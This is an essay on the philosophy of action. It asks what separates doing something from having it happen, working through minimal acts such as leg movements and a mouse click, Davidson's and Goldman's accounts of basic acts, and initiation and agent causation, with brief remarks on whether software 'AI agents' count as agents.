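# From moving a leg to acting on purpose: minimal acts, intentional action and the agency of AI systems

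## What separates doing something from having it happen to you

The philosophy of action is the study of what it is to do something. It starts from a contrast that people draw every day without thinking. Crossing a street, playing a sonata and scratching an itch are things a person does, whereas a nosebleed or a fall caused by a gust of wind merely happens to them. Most cases are easy to sort, but it is much harder to say what makes the difference, and philosophers have mostly worked on this question with very small examples, such as raising an arm. The same question now arises about software that clicks, types and runs code on a computer, which its makers call "agents".

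People deal differently with things an agent does and things that merely happen. Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), gives the example of a dog giving chase. Anyone who tried to dodge it as though it were a flying ball would be making a practical mistake as well as a conceptual one. The distinction matters more with a human pursuer, because one can ask that person for a reason and hold them responsible if they have none.

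### Subtracting the movement

When someone raises an arm, the arm goes up, but an arm can also go up when nobody raises it. Discussions of this difference usually start with a question from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953): what remains if we subtract the arm's going up from the person's raising it? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives a common but contested reading. On this reading, some risings of arms are actions and some are not. A sleeper's arm may go up, for example, when someone tickles the sleeper. An action must therefore contain a further factor that the sleeper's movement lacks, and the philosopher's job is to find it.

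Wittgenstein's remarks cast doubt on whether anything is left over when the arm's going up is subtracted from a person's raising it. The bodily feeling of movement does not seem to be the remainder, because people are certain they raised an arm without first recognising a feeling and checking that they recognised it correctly. Nor is the remainder a wish, since someone who simply raises an arm has not been wishing that it would rise. Trying looks more promising, but people usually raise an arm without trying to. Wittgenstein instead points to people's attitude towards the movement. They do not wait for an arm to go up, as they might wait for a pounding heart to calm down, and its going up does not surprise them. Absence of surprise cannot be the whole difference, because a patient who has already had one knee tapped by a doctor will not be surprised when a tap on the other makes that leg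 kick, yet the kick is still not something the patient does.

Some philosophers doubt that an action is a movement plus some simpler ingredient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several, including Elizabeth Anscombe, who have argued that any such analysis must fail. If they are right, Wittgenstein's question has no answer of the kind people have looked for, although raising an arm would still differ from having it rise.

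In *The Passions of the Soul* (1649, in Jonathan Bennett's English version of 2010), René Descartes counts acts of will, such as willing to walk, as the soul's own actions. He thinks the act of will moves a small gland deep in the brain, which steers a very fine fluid into the nerves to work the muscles. He contrasts this with blinking. If a friend thrusts a hand towards your eyes in fun, you find it hard to keep them open, even though you know the friend will not hurt you. Because your eyes close against your will, Descartes concludes that the body shuts them by itself, much as a watch runs on its spring and wheels.

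On Descartes's picture, what remains after the subtraction is an act of will. His anatomy was abandoned long ago, but answers of this kind survive. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume gave versions, and a modern one replaces Descartes's volition with an intention. Descartes also held that people often walk, as they breathe and eat, without any input from the will, and that such walking is as mechanical as a blink. So the type of movement does not show whether a person is doing something or having it happen to them. Anyone who thinks that a person strolling along deep in conversation is still doing something will think that Descartes drew the line in the wrong place.

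### Davidson's morning

If the type of movement does not settle whether someone did something or had it happen to them, the way people talk about it might. Donald Davidson, whose work set the terms for much of the later debate, examined that idea in "Agency" (1971), now part of *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). The paper opens on an ordinary morning, when the sound of someone practising the violin wakes Davidson. He dozes a bit, gets up, washes, shaves, dresses and goes downstairs, turning off a light in the hall on the way. He pours some coffee, stumbles on the edge of the dining-room rug, and spills the coffee while fumbling for the *New York Times*.

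Davidson counts getting up, washing, shaving, going downstairs and spilling the coffee as things he did, and waking and stumbling as things that happened to him. Dozing could be either. Small changes to the story can also change the classification. A person can stumble on purpose, and if Davidson had turned off the light by accidentally brushing against the switch, it is unclear whether turning it off would have been something he did.

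In English, we can describe nearly all of these events with "I" as the subject and an active verb. Davidson, building on work by Irving Thalberg, shows that we can't tell from this form whether the subject acted. "I danced" describes something the speaker did, but "I contracted malaria" describes an illness. Putting the sentence in the passive doesn't help, because the speaker of "Jones was kicked by me" did the kicking, while the speaker of "Smith was outlived by me" only lived longer.

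A list of action verbs would not separate what people do from what happens to them either. Some verbs do imply agency, so anyone who insulted an uncle did something. But "he blinked", "he coughed" and "he rolled out of bed" could describe an action or something that happened to him, and we need to know more about the occasion to tell which. Even "I spilled the coffee" is true if someone else jiggled my hand.

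Davidson still thinks that the question is worth asking. So many cases are easy that there is probably some principle behind them, and the principle might explain why the hard cases are hard. He grants that the question could turn out to be a misguided one, and that pressing on with it means oversimplifying and setting whole classes of exceptions aside. (His own proposal appeals to intention.)

### Act, action, agent, agency

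The verb "move" can be used with or without an object, as Hyman explains in *Three Fallacies about Action*. "Her leg moved" reports a change of position and leaves open what brought it about, while "She moved her leg" reports that she brought it about. Here, a movement is the change of position that both sentences report. A mere movement is a change in a body or system that happens to it and is not something it does.

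An act is a thing done. "Action" can mean a single act or acts in general, and most writers use "act" and "action" interchangeably. A minimal act is a very small act, such as shifting a leg or pressing a mouse button, considered apart from its effects. The phrase "what someone did" can be broader than any of these terms. Davidson remarks that waking up is perhaps something he did, but not an action.

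An agent is a being with the capacity to act. Some writers, such as Ferrero, use "agency" for this capacity, which a person keeps while unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* instead uses the word for the exercise of the capacity, so a person under anaesthetic shows no agency in that sense.

The words "agent" and "agency" also have a wide sense and a narrow one. In the wide sense, anything that produces effects is an agent, as when soap is called a cleansing agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* trace "agent" in English to a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. In the narrow sense, which philosophers usually have in mind, agency is performing intentional actions. The word "agency" came into fashion late. It doesn't appear in Anscombe's main work on action, from 1957. A search of one index of philosophical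 publications found 678 titles with "action" and 75 with "agency" for 1960 to 1989, against 1,230 and 597 for 1990 to early 2014.

These definitions do not explain much, as Ferrero acknowledges. Defining agency as the capacity to act leaves "act" unexplained. Defining it as the capacity to make things happen would count the sun as an agent because it burns skin, and vinegar because it curdles milk. Ferrero therefore declines to define agency in the introduction, and treats any short definition as a placeholder until the theory is developed.

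People often confuse the question of whether an event was an action with the question of whether a thing is an agent. If my arm moves in a spasm, or because somebody has grabbed it, I am not the agent of that movement, as Ferrero points out, but I am still an agent in the sense of a being that can act. Hyman uses "agent" only for the role something plays in a particular event. A boxer is the agent of the punch he lands and the patient (the one who undergoes the change) of the punch he takes, so on this usage it makes no sense to divide the world permanently into agents and patients.

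In Ferrero's sense, an agent is something that can act, so if an event is a thing's action, that thing is an agent. If the event is not an action, the thing may still be an agent, because it may act a moment later. This matters most when it is doubtful whether the thing is an agent, and Ferrero lists plants, single-celled organisms and robots among such cases. The term "AI agent" applies to software built around an AI model that takes steps towards a goal through tools, for instance by clicking, typing or running code. Software can fit that description whether or not it has agency, so the term doesn't establish that the software is an agent in Ferrero's sense or that its steps are actions.

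### Five movements of a leg

Five cases are useful for testing any account of the difference. In each of them somebody's leg moves, perhaps only by a few centimetres.

- A doctor taps the tendon below a patient's kneecap, and the lower leg kicks.
- Someone sits reading with one leg crossed over the other, and the upper leg bobs up and down without the reader's noticing. (This is the restless bobbing that people can stop once somebody points it out. The faint beat that a pulse gives to a crossed leg is a different thing, and a mere movement.)
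- Someone at a desk idly shifts a leg a little to the left.
- A physiotherapist lifts a patient's relaxed leg off the table.
- Someone in an aisle seat puts out a leg to trip a person walking past.

When a doctor's tap makes a patient's knee jerk, or a physiotherapist lifts a patient's leg, the leg's motion is a mere movement of the patient. The lift is the physiotherapist's action, but the jerk is nobody's action, even if the tap was the doctor's. Putting out a leg to trip someone is, on almost any account, an action by the person whose leg it is.

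The bobbing and the idle shift are the hard cases. The person at the desk would probably agree to having moved the leg, but might be unable to say why. The reader might deny having done anything, and then stop bobbing. Descartes, who used the will as his test, would presumably have grouped the bobbing with the blink. All five people are agents in the sense that they can act, so being an agent cannot be what separates the cases. The difference has to lie in the particular event or in the person's relation to it.

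### Why the examples are so small

Philosophers of action often used examples of about this size from the 1950s to the 1970s, and the examples drew complaints at the time. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), J. L. Austin objected that philosophers treat all actions as equal, "composing a quarrel with striking a match, winning a war with sneezing", and then model them all on supposedly easy cases such as posting letters or moving fingers. He thought the habit rested on a comforting idea that doing anything comes down to moving parts of the body, which he considered about as true as the idea that saying something comes down to moving the tongue.

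The habit of using small movements as examples has some merit. Wittgenstein's subtraction needs pairs of events that look alike but differ in whether anybody did them, and small movements supply such pairs. An arm can trace much the same arc whether its owner raises it or somebody else lifts it. Building a house has no such counterpart, because houses do not go up by accident. Small movements also leave out tools, helpers and luck, which make it harder to say who did what. And people make them directly, without first doing something else that results in them, which Ferrero counts as typical of the standard examples. Davidson had a further reason, since he thought that all larger actions come down to movements of the body, at least if mental acts are set aside.

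But almost all the examples involve humans. Pacherie writes in *Agency* (2026) that philosophers who start from intentional human action then find it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. Examples as simple as moving a finger also show very little long-term planning, which Ferrero counts among the distinctive features of human agency.

Attempts to distinguish the tripping leg from the jerking knee often propose one of three marks of agency. Initiation means that the thing to which we attribute a change started it, and on this view a movement is my action if I start it. Under the intention criterion, an event is someone's action only if that person meant to bring it about under at least one description, even if they are unaware of other true descriptions of it. Under the non-triviality criterion, an act shows agency in the full sense only if it rises above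 some level of consequence, planning, reasoned choice or endorsement.

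## Basic acts: moving a finger, and what is done by moving it

To test initiation, intention and non-triviality as marks of agency, we first need to identify the act to test them on. This is hard because people do most things by doing something else. For example, they vote by raising an arm and light a room by flipping a switch. It seems that not every act can work like this, since someone who always had to do another thing first could never begin. A basic act, which Davidson calls a "primitive action", is one that a person does directly, not by doing anything else.

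### One click, five things done

Suppose Ruth is looking at a novel on a bookshop's website, with the pointer resting on the word "Buy". She moves her right index finger down a few millimetres, and the mouse button goes down with it. The shop's computer records an order, and two days later the bank pays the shop £12. Ruth has emptied her account, having forgotten that it held only £12.

| What Ruth does | By doing what? | What links the two | Does she intend it? |
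|---|---|---|---|
| Moves her finger | Nothing else | – | Yes, at least as "whatever movement it takes" |
| Presses the mouse button | Moving her finger | The finger pushes the button down | Yes |
| Clicks "Buy" | Pressing the button | The pointer is on the word "Buy" | Yes |
| Orders a book | Clicking "Buy" | The shop's rules count the click as an order | Yes |
| Empties her account | Ordering the book | The price equals her balance, and the bank pays it | No |

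We can find the basic act by repeatedly asking "By doing what?" until there is no further answer. The "by" relation holds in only one direction, so although Ruth ordered the book by clicking, she did not click by ordering the book.

The table lists only things that Ruth does. The button going down, the new entry in the shop's records and the fall in her balance are events that her finger's movement causes, but the movement does not cause *her* to empty the account. Arthur Danto, who introduced the terms "basic" and "non-basic" action in the 1960s, missed this distinction at first. Pears quotes Danto's original definition in *The Appropriate Causation of Intentional Basic Actions*. Under that definition, an action is basic when no other action by the same person causes it, which would make non-basic actions effects of basic ones. Davidson objects that when I close a door by moving my hand,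 the movement causes the door to close but does not cause me to close it.

Sometimes the link is not causal at all. If someone in an audience puts up a hand to ask a question, Pears points out, the raised hand does not cause a signal but counts as one by convention. Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), spoke more broadly of one act "generating" another. The lecture notes *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) set out his four kinds of generation, and Ruth's click can illustrate them all:

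- Causal generation: Ruth presses the button because the movement of her finger causes it to go down.
- Conventional generation: her click counts as an order under the shop's rules, much as moving a chess piece can count as checkmating someone.
- Simple generation: spending £12 amounts to emptying the account just because there was £12 in it. In Goldman's example, John outjumps Jim by jumping 18 feet when Jim has managed only 15.
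- Augmentation generation: if Ruth clicks quickly, "clicking quickly" is a fuller description of her clicking.

Moving a finger may not be the basic act here. Goldman raised the problem using the example of an experienced typist, which Pears discusses at length. The typist types the letter S with the second finger of the left hand, but could not say at the time which finger was moving, so it is hard to maintain that the typist meant to move that finger. If people always do basic acts intentionally, the basic act must be typing an S, which involves a typewriter as well as a body.

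Pears replies that the typist has a specific intention to type an S and a general intention to make whatever movement will produce it. Similarly, someone who buys matches from a vending machine intends the mechanism to do whatever delivers the matches, without knowing its parts. A practised computer user such as Ruth may have only a general intention about her finger's movement, and a specific one about the button or even the word on the screen.

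### One action or five?

Anscombe and Davidson would say that Ruth performed one action, and that the table gives five descriptions of it. Anscombe's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is a man who works a lever to pump poisoned water to a house, intending to kill the people inside. He moves his hands, pumps water and poisons the inhabitants in a single action. Anscombe thought that counting several actions here would be like counting the author of *David Copperfield* and the author of *Bleak House* as two men, when both are Dickens.

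Davidson argues for this view with the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. If the movement of her hand were one action and it caused another, the killing, then the queen would have caused herself to kill the king. But once she had moved her hand, there was nothing left for her to do. In moving her hand, she did something that caused his death, and to do that is to kill him. So the killing took no longer than the movement, and did not continue until the king died. By the same reasoning, Ruth had finished emptying her account when her finger had gone down, two days before the bank paid.

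That sounds wrong to many people, which is one reason to prefer Goldman's view that Ruth performed several actions. Another is that the actions seem to have different effects. In an example from *Act individuation and basic acts*, John's piano playing wakes Smith and sends Jones to sleep. It seems true that John's playing woke Smith but false that his putting Jones to sleep did. If the playing and the putting to sleep were one event, they would have the same effects. Goldman also argued that if ordering the book and clicking were the same action, Ruth would have clicked by ordering the book, when in fact she ordered the book by clicking.

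Those who think there is only one action reply that a true sentence can sound false because of how it describes things. Anscombe's comparison is "a man married his widow", which is odd but true, since he married her before she was a widow. The timing problem has been hard to solve, however. Davidson changed his answer about whether Odysseus killed Antinous when he shot the arrow or when Antinous died.

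Goldman's view also has awkward results. On this view, pumping, pumping while smiling and pumping at noon are different properties, so a man who smiles while pumping at noon performs three acts of pumping, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out.

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "action". Hornsby's *Action and aberration* distinguishes the things people do from particular occasions of doing them. Raising one's arm is something many people can do many times, though each raising of an arm happens only once. Everyone can agree that Ruth did five different things. Anscombe and Davidson claim only that her doing one of them was the same event as her doing the others. This greatly weakens the argument from "by", because "by" can link the things done even if there is only one event. The distinction does less to settle when Ruth emptied her account.

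### The accordion effect

Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way we can squeeze what someone did down to a small movement or stretch it to include the effects. In his example, Jones turns a key, opens a door, startles Smith and so kills him, all with one set of bodily movements. Feinberg sometimes wrote as though the action itself grew longer. Davidson thinks the action stays the same and only its description changes.

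Davidson uses the effect as a rough test of agency. Suppose a naval officer presses a button to have a steward bring tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer sank the *Bismarck*, although by mistake. If a wave had thrown the officer against the same button, the ship would still have gone down, but the officer would not have sunk it. Similarly, if someone had jogged Ruth's hand, we would not say that she had ordered a book in the sense that matters here.

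The test works less well when the causal chain includes someone else's intentional action. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, Jones has not shot Clifford, and Davidson leaves open whether we should say that Jones killed him. The test also doesn't explain why the officer's pressing the button was an action.

### Do people only ever move their bodies?

If people do non-basic acts by causing effects, there must be some acts that they don't do in that way. Davidson argues that these are all bodily movements, if "movement" is broad enough to cover standing still and mental acts such as deciding. He also thinks that a non-basic act is the same event as the basic act by which the person does it, so he concludes: "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." In a 1979 note, he conceded that this sentence is misleading out of context. Moving the earth, for instance, sounds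 like more than moving one's body.

Davidson holds that moving my finger is a basic act, not the effect of an earlier act inside my body. He accepts that to point a finger, I contract certain muscles and perhaps make something happen in my brain. But he argues that doing what makes my finger move is the same act as moving it, so I don't have to do something else that causes me to point. I need not know any anatomy to do this, because I intend to do whatever my body has to do for the finger to move.

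A case from Pears shows why it would be odd to treat the nerve impulse as the starting point. A physiologist who wants to record a particular impulse on a meter may be able to send it only by clenching a fist. The clench is then the means of sending the impulse, even though the impulse causes the clench.

The basic act might also seem to include things outside the body. When I tie my shoelaces, I can't say how my fingers move without mentioning the laces, and I may be unable to make those movements without laces in my hands. Davidson replies that I still know my movements under one description, namely that I move my body in just the way required to tie my shoelaces. He admits that such descriptions tend to be trivial. They show that I can intend the bodily movement under some description, but not that it comes first in my thinking, and the example of the experienced typist suggests that it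 often does not.

McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, proposes a different slogan, that we never do more than try. A paralysed patient asked by a physiotherapist to move an arm may try and fail, much as someone might fail to lift a heavy weight. On this view the body belongs with the rest of nature, and our attempts to move it may or may not succeed. McGinn adds that it is unclear where the body ends, since the sleeve goes up with the arm and part of the arm may be prosthetic.

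It is hard to find a sharp edge to the body. The argument from paralysis is less convincing, because it does not show that a separate act of trying comes before every successful movement. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "She tried to turn on the light" may mean only that she did something directed at turning it on, such as flipping a switch. In the paralysed patient, that something might be only brain activity. Zárdai objects in *Agents in Movement* that if actions were inner tryings, anyone watching would see only their results. McGinn also retreats from the slogan. A footballer trying to score hardly thinks about the leg, so McGinn ends by counting the brain's activation of the muscles as an action too, alongside the person's trying.

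Frederick Stoutland thought Davidson's conception of action was too narrow. Leiter Reports' *Two different pictures of how we are related to the world* quotes him contrasting Davidson with Anscombe. In Stoutland's view, activities such as walking, writing and skiing are movements that extend beyond the body, rather than bodily movements plus the events they cause. A person can run only on a surface that pushes back, and someone using a hammer is making an extended bodily movement rather than causing the hammer to move.

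Readers of Leiter Reports objected. One of them, Jimmy Doyle, imagined someone skiing on luminous skis on a moonless night. If an onlooker asks what is making the glowing things move, "the man skiing, whom you can't see" is surely a good answer. Another reader, Daniel Lindquist, doubted that Davidson would deny that some bodily movements are possible only on skis. Davidson's shoelace example supports Lindquist's point, but it is still disputed whether the motion of the laces is part of the act or its first effect. Pressing a mouse button might well be an extended movement in Stoutland's sense, but the changes to the shop's records and Ruth's bank balance would still be only effects of it.

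### Doubts about basic acts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses of "basic" and illustrates them with a baseball pitch. The pitch may be basic in terms of know-how, because the pitcher may be unable to make those hand movements except by throwing a ball. It is causally basic if no other action causes it. It isn't basic in terms of means and ends, because the pitcher throws the ball by moving a hand. Clicking may be similar for a practised computer user.

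Annette Baier's "The Search for Basic Actions" (1971) supplied the term "instrumentally basic" for an act that comes first in the order of means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the article as an early dissent from the view that there must be basic actions. In *Ways and Means* (1972), Baier rejects Danto's and Goldman's versions but keeps the word "basic" for a more interesting class of actions, which are not bodily movements. Her notes to the paper emphasise the skills and techniques that people master, such as speaking.

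Michael Thompson has argued that there may be no basic acts in terms of means and ends. Someone who intentionally pushes a stone somewhere also intentionally pushes it halfway there, and a quarter of the way, and so on, so there is always a smaller act by which the person does the larger one. This is plausible for a heavy stone, since people check their progress as they push. It is less plausible when Ruth moves her finger a few millimetres in a fraction of a second, because she does not seem to move it the first millimetre in order to move it the second.

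Lavin (2012), in *Must There Be Basic Action?*, builds a different argument on Thompson's. Even a basic act takes time, so it must come about through smaller happenings. If the person does not do these, they simply occur, and the person is like Marx's non-worker in relation to the factory's labour, ordering the result and at best watching it arrive. Lavin finds this unacceptable and thinks no argument requires us to accept basic acts. A possible reply is that a practised skill covers the smaller happenings without the person having to plan or represent each one. Either way, Ruth ordered the book by clicking, even if the series of smaller acts has no last member.

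### Kicking a leg by pressing a button

Danto's early idea that one action can cause another may be right in some cases. Kelley (2022), in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action*, argues that people can sneeze by looking up at the sun, or kick a prosthetic leg by pressing a button, and that the first action causes the second. Kelley develops the argument with the case of Ananya, who has lost the normal use of her natural leg after a stroke and moves it with a remote control. She sets the speed, direction and path of a kick, then presses a button, after which she can no longer adjust the kick. On Kelley's view, Ananya kicks intentionally, and pressing the button is a cause of the kick rather than part of it. If so, Davidson is wrong to think that doing one thing by doing another always involves just one action.

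The usual view is that Ananya intentionally *makes* her leg kick but does not intentionally kick. Similarly, according to the older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when someone uses their right arm to push their paralysed left arm, only the right arm's movement is an action. Kelley asks what an ordinary kick has that Ananya's lacks. The difference can't be the power to stop halfway, since people can hardly stop a blink or a snap of the fingers once it has begun. Control also doesn't have to last throughout. Someone can intentionally set off a distant bomb by pressing a button, even though they can't affect what happens between the button and the bomb.

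The bomb example does not settle the matter, because setting off a bomb is just causing it to explode, and everyone agrees that Ananya causes her leg to move. Kelley replies that kicking is more than causing a leg to move in a certain way. Otherwise anyone who tapped their own knee with a doctor's hammer would thereby be kicking. But someone who taps their own knee *in order to* kick seems to meet the conditions that Kelley sets for Ananya, unless the jerk is a movement of the leg rather than of the person. If the conditions are met, a knee jerk, the standard example of a mere movement, could be an intentional action.

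Kelley's argument applies only to a person's own movements, and Kelley does not settle whether the movement of an unattached prosthetic limb would count as one. The changes in the shop's and the bank's records are not Ruth's movements, so they are not further actions of hers, although she did order the book and empty the account.

### What "trivial" describes

Davidson concludes that every action is primitive under some descriptions and not under others, so "primitive" does not pick out a class of actions. Hornsby similarly applies "basic" to the things people do rather than to particular events. She notes that raising an arm is usually basic, but not always, because a person can also lift one arm with the other.

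"Trivial" may work in the same way. "Moving a finger" sounds trivial and "emptying a bank account" does not, but if Anscombe and Davidson are right, both phrases describe the same event. So when we call Ruth's act trivial, we may be saying something about a description of it. If triviality depends on planning or reasons, it will vary with the description, because Ruth chose to order a book but did not choose to empty her account. On Goldman's view, moving the finger and emptying the account are two acts, one trivial and one serious, and we have to say which we mean.

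An event has the same effects however we describe it. The movement of Ruth's finger led to an empty account even if we say only that she moved her finger. Her act counts as minimal only when we leave those effects out of the description.

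## Initiation: why starting a movement is not enough for agency

If we keep asking how Ruth emptied her bank account, we eventually reach the movement of her finger. But this doesn't explain why the movement was something she did. A natural answer is that she started it. If somebody had pushed her finger down, that person would have started it instead. On this view, agency (here, the capacity to act) is the power to start a change.

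Philosophers widely agree that agency involves initiation by the agent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but they disagree about what initiation is. There are three main accounts of how Ruth might start her finger's movement:

- Her mental states cause it. These may be a desire for the book and a belief that clicking will get it, as Davidson and Goldman thought, or an intention, as Michael Bratman and Alfred Mele think.
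- Ruth herself causes it, where "Ruth" means a lasting thing and not an event or state inside her. Roderick Chisholm and Timothy O'Connor defended versions of this view, known as agent causation.
- An act of will, or volition, causes it, and nothing causes the volition. Carl Ginet and Hugh McCann hold this view.

All three accounts require more than a movement that starts inside Ruth. The reason is that a great many things start changes from within.

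### Light switches, nerve cells and hearts

The argument that bare initiation includes too much is short:

1. A nerve cell, a motion-sensitive light switch and a heart all start changes from within.
2. None of them is an agent in the sense in which Ruth is one.
3. So the power to start a change from within is not enough for agency.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) uses the nerve cell and the light switch as examples of things that initiate one of a fixed set of responses to outside stimuli. The switch turns on a lamp when something moves in front of its sensor, and the cell fires when it receives strong enough signals. A heart depends less on outside stimuli. It generates its own rhythm, so it can keep beating for a while outside the body.

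One might object that the light switch doesn't start anything, because it only passes on a change that began elsewhere. As Hyman explains, John Locke similarly thought that a billiard ball which sets another one moving only passes on motion it has received, and that we get the idea of producing motion only from moving our own bodies at will. Hyman replies that motion isn't something one ball can give to another. If producing motion meant adding to the total amount in the world, people couldn't do it either, since the conservation of energy applies to them too, and the energy that moves Ruth's finger came from food she ate.

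We could instead require that nothing outside the thing triggers the change. This would exclude the light switch, but it would also exclude a driver who brakes because the traffic light turns red, and braking is clearly something the driver does. The heart would still qualify, since no outside event triggers each beat. We could also require that no earlier event, inside or outside the thing, triggers the change. On the usual understanding of quantum physics, a radium atom meets that condition when it decays, and nobody thinks the atom is acting. So neither stricter definition of "start" picks out only agents.

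It is also hard to say where a person's movement starts. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) trace behaviour back from the muscles to the motor neurons and then to the motor cortex, and find no clear criterion for where to stop. Because brain activity runs in loops, there may be no single event that starts the movement.

### Could a heart be an agent?

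Hyman accepts that hearts and light switches start changes, but he thinks this makes them agents. In his view, to act is simply to cause change, so a heart acts when it pumps blood and the wind acts when it bends a branch. His main evidence is that verbs such as "bend" mean the same thing whether the subject is a blacksmith or the wind. He argues that if action always involved thought or intention, "bend" would have to mean something different in the two cases.

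Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, defend the same view against Richard Taylor, an advocate of agent causation. Taylor argued that a volume of acid cannot be an agent because it is never "up to" the acid whether it dissolves a lump of zinc. They reply that this shows only that the acid cannot choose whether to use its power. A person who drops the zinc into the acid can choose to do so, and for a reason, but in their view this makes the person a different kind of agent, not the only genuine kind.

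The argument from verbs is weaker than it looks, because a verb can apply with the same meaning both to things people do and to things that happen to them, as "I spilled the coffee" shows. Hyman may still be right that acid is an agent in a perfectly good sense of the word. But being an agent in that sense doesn't help us distinguish Ruth's click from a twitch of her finger.

Chai and Railton take a more moderate position, granting nerve cells and light switches the lowest degree of agency while remarking that we don't think of them as having much. On their account, fuller agency depends on how far a system has seven further capacities, such as representing its surroundings, pursuing goals, planning and learning. A sponge larva cannot plan, but it swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor on a reef, so they see little reason to deny that it is a limited agent.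 If they are right, a light switch has some agency, but starting a change is enough only for a very low degree of it, far below Ruth's.

### Starting in the body and starting by the person

We can make the same argument about a single person without deciding whether hearts are agents. When a reader's crossed leg bobs up and down unnoticed, the movement starts within the reader's nervous system, unlike a knee jerk, which starts with the doctor's tap. But a heartbeat and a nervous tic in an eyelid also start within the body, and most people would say these happen to a person. So if the bobbing is something the reader does, something other than its internal origin must make it so.

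Alvarez and Hyman also draw this distinction. A person's eyelids may flutter because of a tic without the person fluttering them. They argue that we should not confuse what a complex agent does with what its parts do, so even if my heart is an agent, I am not pumping my blood. They also doubt that a person who moves a limb directly causes the brain events that make it move.

The obvious repair is to say that a movement is my action only if *I* start it, and not merely some part of me. That gives the right answer about the heart and the tic, but it may be circular, because we wanted to explain what makes a movement something I do, and starting a movement seems to be something I do. The three accounts of initiation can be seen as attempts to say what "I started it" means without this circularity.

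The account in terms of mental states comes closest to succeeding. It rules out light switches, which have no desires, and my heartbeat, which my intentions don't cause. But on this account, whether I started a movement depends on whether I had the right desires or intentions, so initiation is no longer a separate mark of agency.

Some philosophers also think this account leaves out the agent. Hornsby's *Agency and Alienation* imagines Jane, who learns about all the nerve signals and chemistry involved when a man moves his arm, but from a description that never mentions the man. Jane can understand how the arm comes to move, but she cannot find the man moving it anywhere in the description. In Hornsby's view, adding beliefs and desires doesn't help, because they are just more items in a chain of causes that has no place for the person. Mele answers a similar complaint by saying that the agent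 was never missing, since a human agent is simply a human being who acts. This seems right as far as it goes. We can say what Ruth's clicking consists in without denying that Ruth clicked. But the theory must still explain why some causes inside her count as her starting something and others do not.

### Chisholm's unmoved movers

Those who believe in agent causation restore the person as a cause. *Human Freedom and the Self* (Chisholm, 1964) is the best-known modern statement of this view, and it begins with moral responsibility. Suppose one man shoots another. If he is responsible, Chisholm argues, he must have been able not to shoot. But if some earlier event made him do it, he could no more have held back than a badly built dam could have held back a flood. The same is true if the cause was his own desire, unless he was responsible for having that desire. If nothing caused the shot, nobody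 was responsible for it. Chisholm concludes that if the man is responsible, he himself must have caused an event that no other event caused.

Chisholm explains the idea with an example from Aristotle, in which a man pushes a stone with a staff. The hand's motion causes the staff's motion, which causes the stone's. Chisholm calls this kind of causation, between events, "transeunt". Muscles move the hand, and events in the brain move the muscles, but the man himself causes at least one event, presumably in the brain. Chisholm calls this "immanent" causation. The man needn't know that he has a brain to make this event happen when he picks up the staff, just as he needn't know or care about the air particles he moves. Chisholm concludes that each of us, when we act, is a "prime mover unmoved", and so has a power that some people would reserve for God.

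Many philosophers reject Chisholm's starting point. Davidson wrote that he knew of no argument for a conflict between freedom and determinism that was "more than superficially plausible". But agent causation might still explain what it is to act, whatever we think about responsibility.

### Davidson's dilemma

In "Agency", Davidson argues that it cannot. Suppose Ruth's basic act is moving her finger, and that she causes this act. Is her causing it a separate event from the act?

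If the causing is itself an act, then moving her finger was not basic, because she did it by doing something else. We can also ask what made this new act hers. If she caused it too, she must also have caused her causing of it, and so on without end. If the causing is not an act, we have explained acting in terms of a "causing that is not a doing", which Davidson finds even more obscure.

If the causing is not a separate event, "Ruth caused her act" seems to mean no more than "Ruth acted". Davidson contrasts this with a brick breaking a window, where we can cite a further event, the brick's movement, and look for evidence of a law connecting such movements with broken glass. When the supposed cause is simply Ruth, there is no further event to cite and no law to find, so "nothing is explained".

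Chisholm had already accepted that the causing is not a separate event. The agent causes the brain event without doing anything to cause it. The difference between this and the brain event just happening is that the agent caused it. Chisholm admits that this may not satisfy everyone, but argues that causation between events faces the same problem. If someone asks how "B caused A" differs from "B happened and then A happened", we can only say that in the first case B was the cause. Following the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, Chisholm adds that we may get the idea of a cause from experiencing our own power to produce effects.

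This answers the charge that agent causation is unintelligible well, but it is weaker against the charge that agent causation explains nothing. We learn something from hearing that a brick's movement broke the window, because we know what moving bricks do to glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related objection by C. D. Broad about timing. Ruth was there for several minutes before she clicked. If the cause is just Ruth, and not a change in her, it is hard to see why her finger moved when it did and not a minute earlier.

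Another reply is that agents do not cause their actions at all. Alvarez and Hyman point out that "a movement of Ruth's finger" can mean either her moving the finger or the finger's going down. Ruth causes the finger to go down, and her action is her causing it to do so. There is then no further act of causing the action, so the regress never begins. O'Connor also denies that agents cause their actions, although Alvarez and Hyman note that he still counts actions as events. Hornsby agrees that agents cause what follows from their actions. A driver who slams on the brakes causes the car to stop, but does not cause her slamming on the brakes.

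This deals with the regress, but "Ruth caused her finger to go down" means little more than "Ruth moved her finger". Hyman accepts this because he defines action only to show how the ideas of action, cause and change are connected, not to build action out of simpler parts. But someone who is unsure whether the reader moved the bobbing leg will be just as unsure whether the reader caused it to bob.

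The idea that Ruth is a cause might seem less odd if causation by things, as opposed to events, were ordinary. O'Connor's *Agent causation* (1995) treats agent causation and event causation as two species of a single basic idea, the production of an effect. Swinburne (2012), in *Agent Causation*, argues that even in physical cases the substance causes the effect, not an event involving it. On that view Ruth's being a cause is neither odd nor distinctive, because the brick is a cause in the same way. For Swinburne, persons differ from bricks because they exercise their power intentionally, so intention again separates them, not the power to start things.

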